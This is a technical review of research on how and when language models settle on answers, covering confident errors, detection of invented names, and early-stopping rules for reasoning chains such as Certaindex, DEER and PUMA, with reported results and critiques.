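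However, a probability of 0.2 is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. A model that has narrowed a question down to four equally plausible cities gives the right one a probability of 0.25. Or suppose that on a certain kind of question, a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Whenever the first is wrong, the right answer has a probability of 0.4, so the error counts as a commitment failure even though the model was uncertain and its probabilities were accurate.

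### When only the first token matches

In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with a token from the right answer's set and then continued differently. For example, it might write "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. The probability of the token "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith's total even if all of it comes from other people called Adam. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases the measure can't distinguish support for the right answer from support for another name with the same beginning.

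The problem is worse for common opening words. If one accepted name of a band begins with "The", that word joins the set, but a model may start almost any answer with it. Gupta and colleagues' finding that function words lead the predictions from the early layers also applies here, so a high probability on "The" is weak evidence that the model knows the band.

In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77% and 83% of the answers that were marked wrong but started with a matching token also had a second token that fitted an accepted name. The researchers give the example of "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington". But the test they describe accepts any output containing an accepted name, as "George Washington Carver" does, so either the test is stricter than they describe or the example is not a real case. Some of these errors may be right answers in a form that the test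 missed, a problem that *Knowing but Not Saying* found to be common.

In the remaining cases, such as Saint Basil's, the model's first token matched no spelling of the right answer. These cases make up 3 to 10% of all wrong answers, and they are better evidence that the model held the right answer but gave another. But "C" might have begun "Church" as well as "Cathedral", so the probability mass on that token is closer to an upper limit on the model's support for the right answer.

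The researchers also tried full-sentence answers, in which the name comes later. Their main text reports that when the model gets the name wrong, the right concept has an average mass of 0.77 at the name, but an appendix describes the mass in such answers as essentially zero throughout. Until someone explains the discrepancy, only the short answers are usable evidence.

### Is the probability really split?

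Yeom and colleagues investigated why a model gives a wrong answer when the right one has substantial support. They compared 840 right answers with 128 cases from Qwen3.5-9B in which the first token matched no accepted name. Both groups passed the 0.2 threshold. The most probable spelling of the right answer had an average probability of 0.78 when the model answered correctly and 0.26 when it did not. In their abstract, they attribute this gap to the model concentrating probability on one spelling when it is right and spreading it over several when it is wrong.

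Data in the paper's own appendix favour a simpler explanation, that the model gave the right concept much less probability when it answered wrongly. The right concept's total probability, over all spellings, was about 0.26 for wrong answers and 0.79 for right ones, although both groups passed the same threshold. In the typical wrong answer, a single spelling held 98% of the right concept's probability, so very little was split among other spellings. Part of the gap follows from how the groups are defined, because a token that loses to another can't have a probability above 0.5, while the token that opens a right answer can have any probability up to 1.

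To test how many wrong answers splitting had caused, the researchers grouped the spellings among the 50 most probable tokens and chose the group with the highest total probability. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, this corrected only 1.8% and 2.4% of the cases in which the first token matched no accepted name. In the base versions of the same models, it corrected 6.7% and 5.7%. Errors like the Saint Basil's example are therefore real but uncommon. Splitting is a greater concern for settling statistics than for the answers themselves, because those statistics are affected by every change in the top-ranked token.

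Instruction tuning does change how much probability the model gives the wrong answer. In the same type of case, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size in instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In base models, it was close to 0.3 at nearly every size. Yeom and colleagues call this effect sharpening and argue that it makes both right and wrong answers more decisive.

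The claim that instruction tuning is why commitment failures become more common in larger models goes too far. At the 0.2 threshold, the rate was 42% in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 41% in the tuned version. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 40% in the base version and 47% in the tuned version. The rate also rose with size among the base Llama models, from 18% at one billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion. Tuning seems to affect the models' confidence in their errors more than the number of errors.

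### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A better test of whether the model knew the answer is to have it answer the question correctly first. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. They counted a question as known if the model gave the exact answer consistently over six attempts, one using the most probable token at each step and five with some randomness. A lucky guess is much less likely to pass this test than a test that requires only one correct answer.

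The researchers then asked the known questions again after a short introduction. One introduction was written as if by a child who needed help with a school project. The other, which contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test on which Bob "will try his best" and a guess is better than no answer. Neither introduction mentioned the topic of the question or suggested a wrong answer, and each prompt included one worked example. After the researchers discarded outputs that were only synonyms or variant spellings of the right answer, most of the models still had more than 1,000 errors on up to 20,000 known questions.

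They measured the model's certainty in three ways: by the probability of the first token of the answer, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. To measure the first token of the answer itself, they skipped openings such as "The" and "answer", which avoids one of the problems in the study by Yeom and colleagues. To decide what counts as certain, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold $t$ that makes the fewest mistakes:

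$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big( \#\{\text{wrong, certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right, certainty} < t\} \big)$$

Between 10 and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model and the measure. With the child's message, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a probability above 0.5. In its instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability above 0.9, which fits the sharpening that Yeom and colleagues found. Certainty on errors was as high in Gemma-2-27B as in Gemma-2-9B, or slightly higher. A program that withholds answers when certainty is low would let all these errors through.

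The high-certainty errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would explain. Of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong with high probability under at least one of the two introductions, 27% were wrong with high probability under both. For randomly chosen errors, the overlap was under 4%. This comparison somewhat favors the view that the high-certainty errors are special, because certainty probably carries over from one prompt to another whether the answer is right or wrong. Comparing them with an equal number of the least certain errors would show whether they are special.

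Some of the errors may be imitation, like those Halawi and colleagues induced with false labels. Bob is the weaker student and only needs to pass, so a model writing a plausible continuation of the story might have him get a question wrong. The child's message gives the model less reason to answer wrongly, but certain errors occurred there too.

In the follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested whether these answers were still available inside the models. They steered the models towards true answers, as CAA does. Steering can bring out only facts the model has stored. It reduced errors by as much as 22% on known questions and by less than 8% on questions the model had consistently failed. The difference supports their division of questions into known and unknown, although most errors of both kinds remained.

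Both studies measured certainty at the output, not layer by layer. A wrong answer with a final probability of 0.9 could have ranked first since the early layers, or it could have overtaken the right one near the end, as in GPT-J.

### Real and invented names

Models make confident errors about facts they know, and they also answer confidently about things that don't exist. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gave the small open model Phi-2 matching sentence openings about real and invented people. Phi-2 completed "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil", and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the" with "first practical electric motor". It also wrote that Marie Curie discovered polonium and radium, and that the fictional Helena Brandström discovered "a new species of moth".

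The entropy of the next token was lower for the real inventors (1.5 to 2.5) than for the invented ones (3.4 to 6.3), so a threshold on entropy would have separated the two groups. But Tuomi also asked for the heights of two mountains in New Zealand, and the entropy was 2.14 for the real Mount Cook and 2.36 for the invented Mount Silverhorn, both within the range of the real inventors. The model gave 3,724 metres for Mount Cook, which is correct, and about 2,800 metres for Mount Silverhorn. The sentence calls for a plausible height, and a model can put most of its probability on plausible heights without having any information about the mountain.

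*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes the same limitation and a second one. A model trained to decline questions it can't answer produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so a refusal looks as certain as a recalled fact. Entropy therefore becomes less useful as models get better at refusing.

Tuomi looked for a difference in the content of the internal states instead. The method subtracts the state for the invented name from the state for the real one at the same layer, then multiplies the result by the output matrix:

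$$\Delta_\ell = \left(h_\ell^{\text{real}} - h_\ell^{\text{invented}}\right) W_U$$

Anything the two sentences share cancels out, so the highest values belong to tokens that the real name favours and the lowest to tokens that the invented name favours. At layer 28 of 32, Tesla's side contained "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's contained only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". Mount Cook's side had "volcano" and "climbers", while Mount Silverhorn's had round numbers such as 1100 and 1200. The result held when Tuomi paired Tesla, Curie and Newton with Halvard Kessler, an invented name with the same number of tokens.

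Tuomi picked these few pairs by hand and tested them in one model with 2.7 billion parameters. At the end of a sentence, a late layer mostly holds candidates for the next word, so electrical terms are to be expected on Tesla's side after "invented the". "Volcano" is better evidence because it could not be a height, but it shows only that the model associates something with Mount Cook, not that it has stored the height.

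Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated these two kinds of knowledge in a larger experiment with four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka gave the models 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) and asked them to say in one sentence who or what each was. Before the models wrote anything, Brzezinka measured how concentrated activity in the feed-forward blocks was in a few neurons. This measure distinguished famous from invented names with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. Semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers and only for athletes, reached 0.71 to 0.83.

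The neuron measure detects fame rather than existence, since it distinguished famous names from real but obscure ones just as well. Recognising a name also didn't mean that a model could describe the person. Under strict grading, the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Some answers failed because the 64-token limit cut them off, but under more lenient grading the figures were still only 6 and 33. Across 2,520 answers about all three kinds of athlete, the models refused only twice and hedged once.

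Among the famous athletes, the neuron measure separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the entropy of the first token did. Semantic entropy did better, with AUROCs of up to 0.87, but it requires the model to answer every question five times.

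## Stopping a chain of reasoning when the answer stops changing

Most of the measures so far are taken inside the network while it computes a single token. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers, and its answer can settle partway through. Developers want to find this point because every later token adds time and expense without changing the result. Their attempts to stop there show how often an answer that looks settled would have stayed the same if the model had continued.

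### Asking for the answer early

An unfinished chain of reasoning is ordinary text, so a researcher can ask the model for its answer partway through, without the lens needed to read an intermediate layer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program gives the model the question and the first $B$ tokens of its chain, adds the marker that closes the reasoning, and asks for the answer. Repeating this with larger values of $B$ gives a series of forced answers.

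Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, do this while the chain is still running. Every 64 tokens, their program inserts "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of a final-answer box. It records what the model writes in the box, then deletes the inserted text and the answer so that they cannot influence later reasoning, and lets the chain continue.

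In a chain with $T$ steps, $a_t$ is the answer the model gives when forced to answer after step $t$. The settling step $s$, the counterpart of the settling layer, is the earliest step from which every forced answer matches $a_T$. Liu and Wang (2025) call $s/T$ the answer convergence ratio. If the forced answers over ten steps are 8, 8, 12, 8, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 12, the final answer first appears at step 3 but settles at step 5, so the ratio is 0.5.

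The ratio depends heavily on the kind of question. It was most often near 0 on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions that people typed into Google. It was most often about 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, which contain school and competition mathematics, and about 0.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a harder mathematics competition. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found the same contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose final answers could be read far earlier on MMLU questions that rely on recall than on GPQA.

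A model that settles on a trivia answer before any reasoning may have recalled a fact, since recall takes no written steps, or it may just as well have guessed. A model that never stored the answer has nothing to work out, so it may keep its first guess to the end. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model on questions about future events, where there was no fact to recall. When the model was forced to answer before any reasoning, its answer still matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions.

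The early answer may also be wrong because the model failed to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that names the same wrong venue for Oasis's first gig in all eight responses. If it reasons first, it may write that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for early gigs, and then give the right name. The written context could help the model recall the stored fact or let it infer the answer from related facts. In either case, the answer at step 0 would not have shown that the model could reach the right answer.

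Forcing a model to answer does not always stop its reasoning. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for words such as "wait" and new reasoning markers after a forced stop, and found them in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's earliest stops but almost never in gpt-oss-20b's. A model that keeps reasoning inside its answer may give an answer it had not yet reached when it was interrupted. Researchers limit this by allowing only 20 to 50 tokens for a forced answer.

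### Certaindex

Certaindex, the measure that Fu and colleagues propose, is the share of the last $w$ forced answers that match the current one:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a_k]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the last five answers are 46, 46, 37, 46 and 46, the score is 0.8. The program ignores answers that contain hedging words such as "wait" or "hmm", and it stops the chain once the score reaches a chosen threshold. This stopping rule is close to the patience rule that *BERT Loses Patience* applied to layers.

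Fu and colleagues say that a stable answer indicates certainty whether or not it is correct. That is enough for saving computation, because stopping early loses no accuracy if the full chain would have ended on the same wrong answer. They also argue mathematically that the answer converges to the full chain's answer as the run of matching answers grows. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how long the run has to be in practice.

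*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that stopping early can work. When Qwen3-4B was made to answer at points along its chain of reasoning, its answer changed on only 32% of questions. Stopping early saved 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%.

### A test of 3,520 stopping rules

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested whether any stopping rule based on agreement between answers is safe and also saves computation. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, write one full chain of reasoning per problem for each of three random seeds, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. They then kept the chains unchanged and made the models answer at fixed points in them, so every rule was tested on the same text.

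Each of the 3,520 rules required a set share of the most recent answers to match, with the share ranging from 60 to 100% and the number of answers from 1 to 30. The rules also differed in how often the model had to give an answer, how early they allowed a stop, and whether they excluded hedged or badly formed answers. Before the evaluation, the researchers fixed three standards in their own project files, but not with an outside registry. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by 1 percentage point and required a 10% saving in tokens. The loosest allowed a fall of 3.5 points and required a 30% saving. Most of the 18 combinations of model, problem set and seed also had to show some saving.

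No rule met any of the three standards. Only 40 rules stayed within the 1-point limit, and none of them saved more than 0.2% of the tokens. The smallest loss was 2.7 points among rules that saved 10% of the tokens, and 11.8 points among those that saved 30%. Fu and colleagues' own rule, at its default setting, lost 56 points on one model and 70 on the other.

The result depends partly on how the problems are weighted. Mo and colleagues weighted all 18 combinations equally, so eight problems from one competition counted as much as 100 from MATH-500. When every problem is weighted equally, the best rule within the 1-point limit saves 9.1%, just short of the standard. The standard was also unusually hard to meet on the one-fifth of problems used for selection. None of the 478 rules that met the strictest standard on the training problems met it on the selection problems, though 364 of them met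 it again on the final test problems. A study with only one set of problems could easily have reported a rule that works.

### What the early answers were

A program that stops at the first sign of agreement usually stops far too soon. On 1,500 chains from the DeepSeek model on MATH-500, Mo and colleagues looked for the first three consecutive forced answers that matched and contained no hedging. They found such a run in 1,477 chains. The answer at that point was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the chains ran to the end.

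To find out whether the model already had these early answers, the researchers forced each answer twice from the same text, wording the request differently each time. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording was noticeably more accurate overall. Many early answers therefore depended on the wording of the request. In some of these cases the model may still have had a candidate answer, since a small change in wording could also change which of two almost equally likely candidates was more probable.

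Two annotators then read 134 cases in which the forced answers had agreed on something wrong.

| What the annotators found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model had settled on a wrong answer | 33 | 24.6% |
| The model had not yet reached an answer | 76 | 56.7% |
| The answer came from the format of the request | 25 | 18.7% |

These cases come from one model with short chains and a stopping rule that required little agreement, which makes unfinished answers more likely. The shares would probably differ under a stricter rule.

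Individual chains show how each kind arises. One problem was to find a cosine whose value is −24/25. The model's first forced answer was 0, which it repeated 27 times, over nearly half the chain, before it worked out the right value. Zero is a common answer to mathematics problems, much as "not" is a common word after "It is" in the Isaac Barrow example. Another problem was to find what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. The forced answer was "D" for more than two thirds of the chain, although the question had no lettered options, and the right answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last reading. On a third problem, the model changed its answer from 52 to 154 and gave 154 for the last 62 readings. The right answer was 116, so in this case the model did settle on a wrong answer.

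Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, deliberately changed a small DeepSeek model's forced answers. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that a different, false answer was right. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the false answer 64.4% of the time. But when it continued reasoning, it ended on the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the insertion (94.4%).

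### Twelve matching answers

Requiring a longer run of matching answers removes many of these mistakes. Mo and colleagues tested one rule for each run length on 3,420 chains from both models. The rule that required 12 matching answers in a row, forced 128 tokens apart, stopped 2,045 of the chains that would have finished within their token limit. Of those, 216 (10.6%) would later have abandoned the answer.

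Of these 216 stops, 155 kept a wrong answer that the model would have corrected, and 16 kept a right answer that it would have changed to a wrong one. In the remaining 45, the stopped chain and the full chain gave different wrong answers. The other 1,829 stops gave the same answer as the full chain. Stopping early therefore produced 139 fewer right answers across the 2,045 stopped chains, which lowered their accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. Some imbalance is unavoidable because most full chains end with the right answer, so stopping early has more chances to lose a right answer than to avoid a wrong one.

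The next table shows the effect of longer runs. Its middle columns also include chains that ran out of tokens, which count as wrong if not stopped early. Including them raises the number of right answers saved at a run length of 12 from 16 to 57.

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer later abandoned | Right answers blocked | Right answers saved | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 1,751 | 41 | 92% |
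| 3 | 33.7% | 879 | 47 | 76% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 485 | 52 | 60% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 155 | 57 | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 42 | 40 | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 30 | 39 | 8% |

The share of premature stops falls quickly at first and then levels off at about 7%, so Fu and colleagues' argument about long runs offers little reassurance at practical run lengths. But stopping on agreement does better in the table than the failure of all 3,520 rules suggests. Requiring 24 matching answers loses a net two right answers and saves 13% of the tokens, which would satisfy the strictest limits on accuracy and saving if all these problems counted equally. The saving is small because such long agreement comes late.

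### One chain is not several votes

Matching answers are strong evidence that the answer is right when they come from independent attempts. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is wrong 30% of the time. Three independent attempts are all wrong 2.7% of the time and all right 34.3% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is wrong in about 7% of cases. If the three attempts always share the same mistake, their agreement adds no evidence and the answer is wrong in 30% of cases.

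Successive readings of one chain, like the predictions of successive layers, are much closer to the second case, because each reading contains all the text of the one before. Self-consistency, the voting method to which Xie and colleagues added layer agreement, avoids this dependence by having the model write separate chains. Mo and colleagues give the dependence as one reason agreement fails, but they ran no experiment that varied it.

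The difference matters even more for confabulation. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday three times, it gave three different dates, which showed that it was guessing. Three answers forced from one chain that already contained "3 July" would probably all be 3 July, because the model could copy it. But a falsehood learned in training can also appear in every separate chain.

Agreement over a completed chain is better evidence than early agreement, because the answer has stayed the same through every correction the model made. In 186 of Mo and colleagues' 1,500 chains, all the non-blank forced answers matched from beginning to end, and 97.8% of these chains were right. In 1,205 chains the last five answers matched, and 90.4% were right. But 90.7% of all full chains were right, so agreement among the last five answers adds no information. Agreement throughout does help, but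 it occurs in only about 13% of the right chains and 3% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.55.

Those 186 chains may also have been on easier problems. Zhou and colleagues show how strongly difficulty can affect such comparisons. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model's forced answers improved by 8.5 points in the chains that continued. But the easier problems finished first and dropped out of the average, which lowered it by 16.8 points, so accuracy among chains still running fell by 8.3 points overall. A late settling step may likewise mean only that the problem was hard.

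### Reading confidence: DEER

DEER, short for Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning, looks at how probable an answer is instead of how often it recurs. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, wait until the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks the boundary between two lines of thought. The program replaces that word with a request for a trial answer and averages the highest probability at each of the answer's $n$ tokens:

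$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_v p_i(v)$$

If $C$ is above a threshold, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise the program deletes the trial answer and the chain continues.

Yang and colleagues based DEER on the observation that models often reach the right answer early. On about 75% of AIME problems, a 14-billion-parameter model gave the right answer at one or more early stopping points. On GPQA, it kept 35.1% of its correct answers after a fifth of the reasoning, but GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would keep 25%. The AIME result is more convincing because the answers are whole numbers up to 999, which are harder to guess. In four DeepSeek models, DEER shortened the reasoning by 31 to 43% and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

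Mo and colleagues ran a version of DEER on their frozen chains. It met all three standards, losing 0.33 points and saving 28.2% at the strictest. They then swapped the two methods' signals and stopping points to see which caused the difference.

| Signal | Where the program reads it | Largest saving within 1 point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Mo and colleagues' schedule | 0.2% |
| Agreement | boundaries in the reasoning | 3.9% |
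| Confidence | Mo and colleagues' schedule | 13.9% |
| Confidence | boundaries in the reasoning | 28.3% |

Both changes help, but confidence helps more. A likely reason is that agreement doesn't take into account how probable each answer is. A placeholder can be the top answer 27 times in a row and still have a low probability each time.

However, DEER needs a well-chosen threshold. In the same experiment, it lost 2.75 points at a threshold of 0.97, 5.9 at 0.95 and 11.4 at 0.90. Some models are also too confident in their trial answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that, for the Qwen3 models, DEER also requires the model to end its reasoning itself after the trial answer. On MATH-500, this requirement alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold alone.

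### Checking whether the reasoning has finished: PUMA

An answer can look ready while the model is still exploring alternatives. PUMA, which Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, therefore checks the reasoning before it checks the answer. A small language model turns each step $r_t$ into a vector $f(r_t)$. Its training taught it to give similar vectors to steps that repeat the same content and different vectors to steps that make progress. The program compares each step with the one before:

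$$\text{sim}_t = \cos\big(f(r_{t-1}), f(r_t)\big)$$

If the similarity exceeds 0.35, the program treats the step as redundant and prompts the model for a trial answer. It does this again at the next redundant step. The chain stops if the two answers match, the first answer's confidence is above 0.98, and the second's is at most 0.03 lower. A fallback rule stops chains of more than 50 steps that keep repeating themselves.

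Across five models and five test sets, PUMA saved 26.2% of the tokens without reducing average accuracy. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy rose from 58.0 to 60.2%, but nearly all of that gain came from AIME 2024, where ten points amount to three problems. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points without the redundancy check, 2.9 without the requirement that answers match, and 6.5 without the confidence check. Checking that answers match is therefore useful alongside other signals, but confidence contributes the most here too.

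Newer models have been harder to stop early without losing accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods on five models, using DEER's default settings and PUMA's original redundancy detector. Dynasor is the system that applies Certaindex, and "convergence" is Liu and Wang's stopping rule. These are the average accuracies on mathematics and science.

| Model | Full chain | Dynasor | Convergence | DEER | PUMA |
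|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 56.3% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 70.9% | 74.1% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 51.9% | 65.6% | 68.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 59.9% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |

Every method lost accuracy on every model. PUMA did best on three of them, but on Qwen3.5-4B it lost 15 points and did worse than the simpler convergence rule. DEER's default threshold may explain some of its losses, given how sensitive DEER was to the threshold in Mo and colleagues' experiment.

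### Questions about facts

Mathematics problems rarely test recall, so they are of little use for judging whether a settled answer is a fact the model knows. Nguyen and colleagues also used TruthfulQA and HaluEval, which are more relevant to that question. The next table includes accuracy without reasoning.

| Model | No reasoning | Full chain | Dynasor | Convergence | DEER | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
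| Gemma 4 E4B | 52.5% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 56.0% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.9% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.4% | 56.9% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7% | 63.5% | 55.3% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 54.1% | 56.5% | 55.9% |

Full reasoning adds only 3 to 8 points of accuracy on these tests, so stopping early can lose less. Even so, Qwen3.5-4B was about six points less accurate with DEER than with no reasoning at all, but R1-Qwen3-8B was more accurate with DEER than with the full chain. High confidence in an early answer is evidently a better sign that the answer is correct in some models than in others.

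A perfect stopping rule, which uses hindsight to choose the shortest reasoning budget that gives a right answer, would raise Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 56.9% to 68.3%. The higher figure overstates what the model knows because HaluEval's questions have only two possible answers, so whenever the forced answer differs between budgets, at least one budget gives the right answer.

Chance also makes it harder to interpret right answers that later disappear. In R1-Qwen3-8B, after one method had stopped on a right answer, methods that stopped later in the same chain were wrong 20.6% of the time on HaluEval and 1.4% on AIME. The model may have known some of the answers it lost on HaluEval, but many may have been lucky guesses, which are far more common with HaluEval's two possible answers than with AIME's thousand. For Gemma 4 E4B, the rate was instead higher on AIME (9.6%) than on HaluEval (3.1%).

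## Verdicts that are fixed before they are written

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows which answer it ranks first, but not by how much. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked both the leading answer and its margin at each token, without making the model write anything extra, to find out how long before the verdict its preference became stable. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, arithmetic questions with yes-or-no answers and had it write out its working before the verdict.

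### The log-odds of a verdict

The main task was to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model filled in a template of five lines: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, a program computed how likely the model was to continue with each of the two verdicts. Write $S_t(\text{yes})$ for the logarithm of the total probability of the accepted ways to write a "yes" verdict from token $t$, and $S_t(\text{no})$ for the same quantity for "no". The log-odds are the difference:

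$$\delta_t = S_t(\text{yes}) - S_t(\text{no})$$

In the middle of a sum, both continuations are presumably very unlikely, but the log-odds depend only on their ratio. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is

$$P_t(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta_t}}$$

At $\delta_t = 0$ the two verdicts are equally likely. At 2, "yes" has a probability of about 88%, and at −2, "no" does.

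Zhang and colleagues define the model's commitment point as the earliest token at which the log-odds favour the verdict it eventually writes by at least 2, provided that the favoured verdict does not change again before the model writes it. The lead is the number of tokens between this point and the token at which a program reading the text can first identify the verdict.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
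|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.6 | −1.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

The margin for "yes" is large enough at token 4, but this doesn't count because "no" is ahead again at token 5. "Yes" stays ahead from token 6 onwards, so token 6 is the settling step. The model commits at token 7, where the margin reaches 2, and the lead is three tokens. The dip to 1.6 at token 8 doesn't matter, because after commitment only the favoured verdict has to stay the same.

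### How early the preference settled

Besides the standard template, Zhang and colleagues tried one with different wording and one that ended in "affirmative" or "negative". In a fourth condition, the task was to determine whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another.

| Condition | Responses | Accuracy | Mean position of verdict | Mean lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, standard template | 96 | 100% | token 43.1 | 17.4 tokens |
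| Even or odd, different wording | 96 | 100% | token 53.8 | 19.7 tokens |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 100% | token 41.3 | 17.2 tokens |
| Comparing two sums | 64 | 84.4% | token 36.6 | 31.1 tokens |

The leads depend little on the choice of margin. With a margin of 8 (a probability of 99.97%), the mean leads still ranged from 13.7 to 20.8 tokens. Two Qwen2.5 models and GLM-4-9B also settled before the verdict.

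The leads on the even-or-odd task are less impressive than they look. The medians were only 9 or 10 tokens, so some long leads raise the averages. Once the model has written "parity = even", a reader can already tell what the verdict will be, but the program still counts it as unwritten. In a stricter rerun, the mean leads on this task fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens, which may be little more than the model needs to write "Verdict:". In those responses, the preference may have settled only after the model had written "even" or "odd".

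The comparison task gives better evidence of an early preference. Its verdict settled about 5 tokens into the response on average, when the model had barely begun its working. A model can often tell which of two sums is larger without computing either exactly, whereas whether a total is even depends on every number in it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Trained probes predicted a model's final answer from its internal state before it had written any reasoning. Their AUROC was 0.81 to 1.00 on three kinds of question, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

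In longer reasoning without a template, the preference can settle abruptly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b's solutions to mathematics problems and found that the sentence with the largest effect typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the sentence with the second largest. They also measured when the answer reached its final form, not whether it was right. They kept only reasoning chains that had made the correct answer much more likely, so their results can't show whether wrong answers settle differently.

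An early preference might cause the verdict or merely predict it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's internal state in a direction associated with one verdict. At the greatest strength they tested, the log-odds moved by an average of 0.12 in the intended direction, compared with an average margin of 2.58. The favoured verdict changed in only 1.6% of states, and in a small test, none of the written verdicts changed. The log-odds predict the verdict well, but the experiment doesn't show that they control it.

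### Right and wrong verdicts

Only the comparison task produced wrong verdicts, so it is the only one that can show whether they settle differently from right ones.

| Verdict | Responses | Mean lead | Mean number of changes in the favoured verdict | Mean final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, settled | 54 | 32.9 tokens | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| Wrong, settled | 8 | 18.6 tokens | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Wrong, never settled | 2 | none | 9.0 | 0.9 |

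In every settled response, right or wrong, the model's stable preference matched the verdict it went on to write. This is true by definition, because a preference for the other verdict would not have counted as commitment. It is more informative that eight of the ten wrong verdicts settled at all, since this means a model can hold a stable preference for a wrong answer well before writing it.

The wrong verdicts had a mean lead of 18.6 tokens, compared with 31.1 for all verdicts in the condition. Wrong answers may therefore settle later, after more changes of preference and with a smaller margin. Kim, Yoo and Oh found a weak tendency in the same direction when they measured settling across layers.

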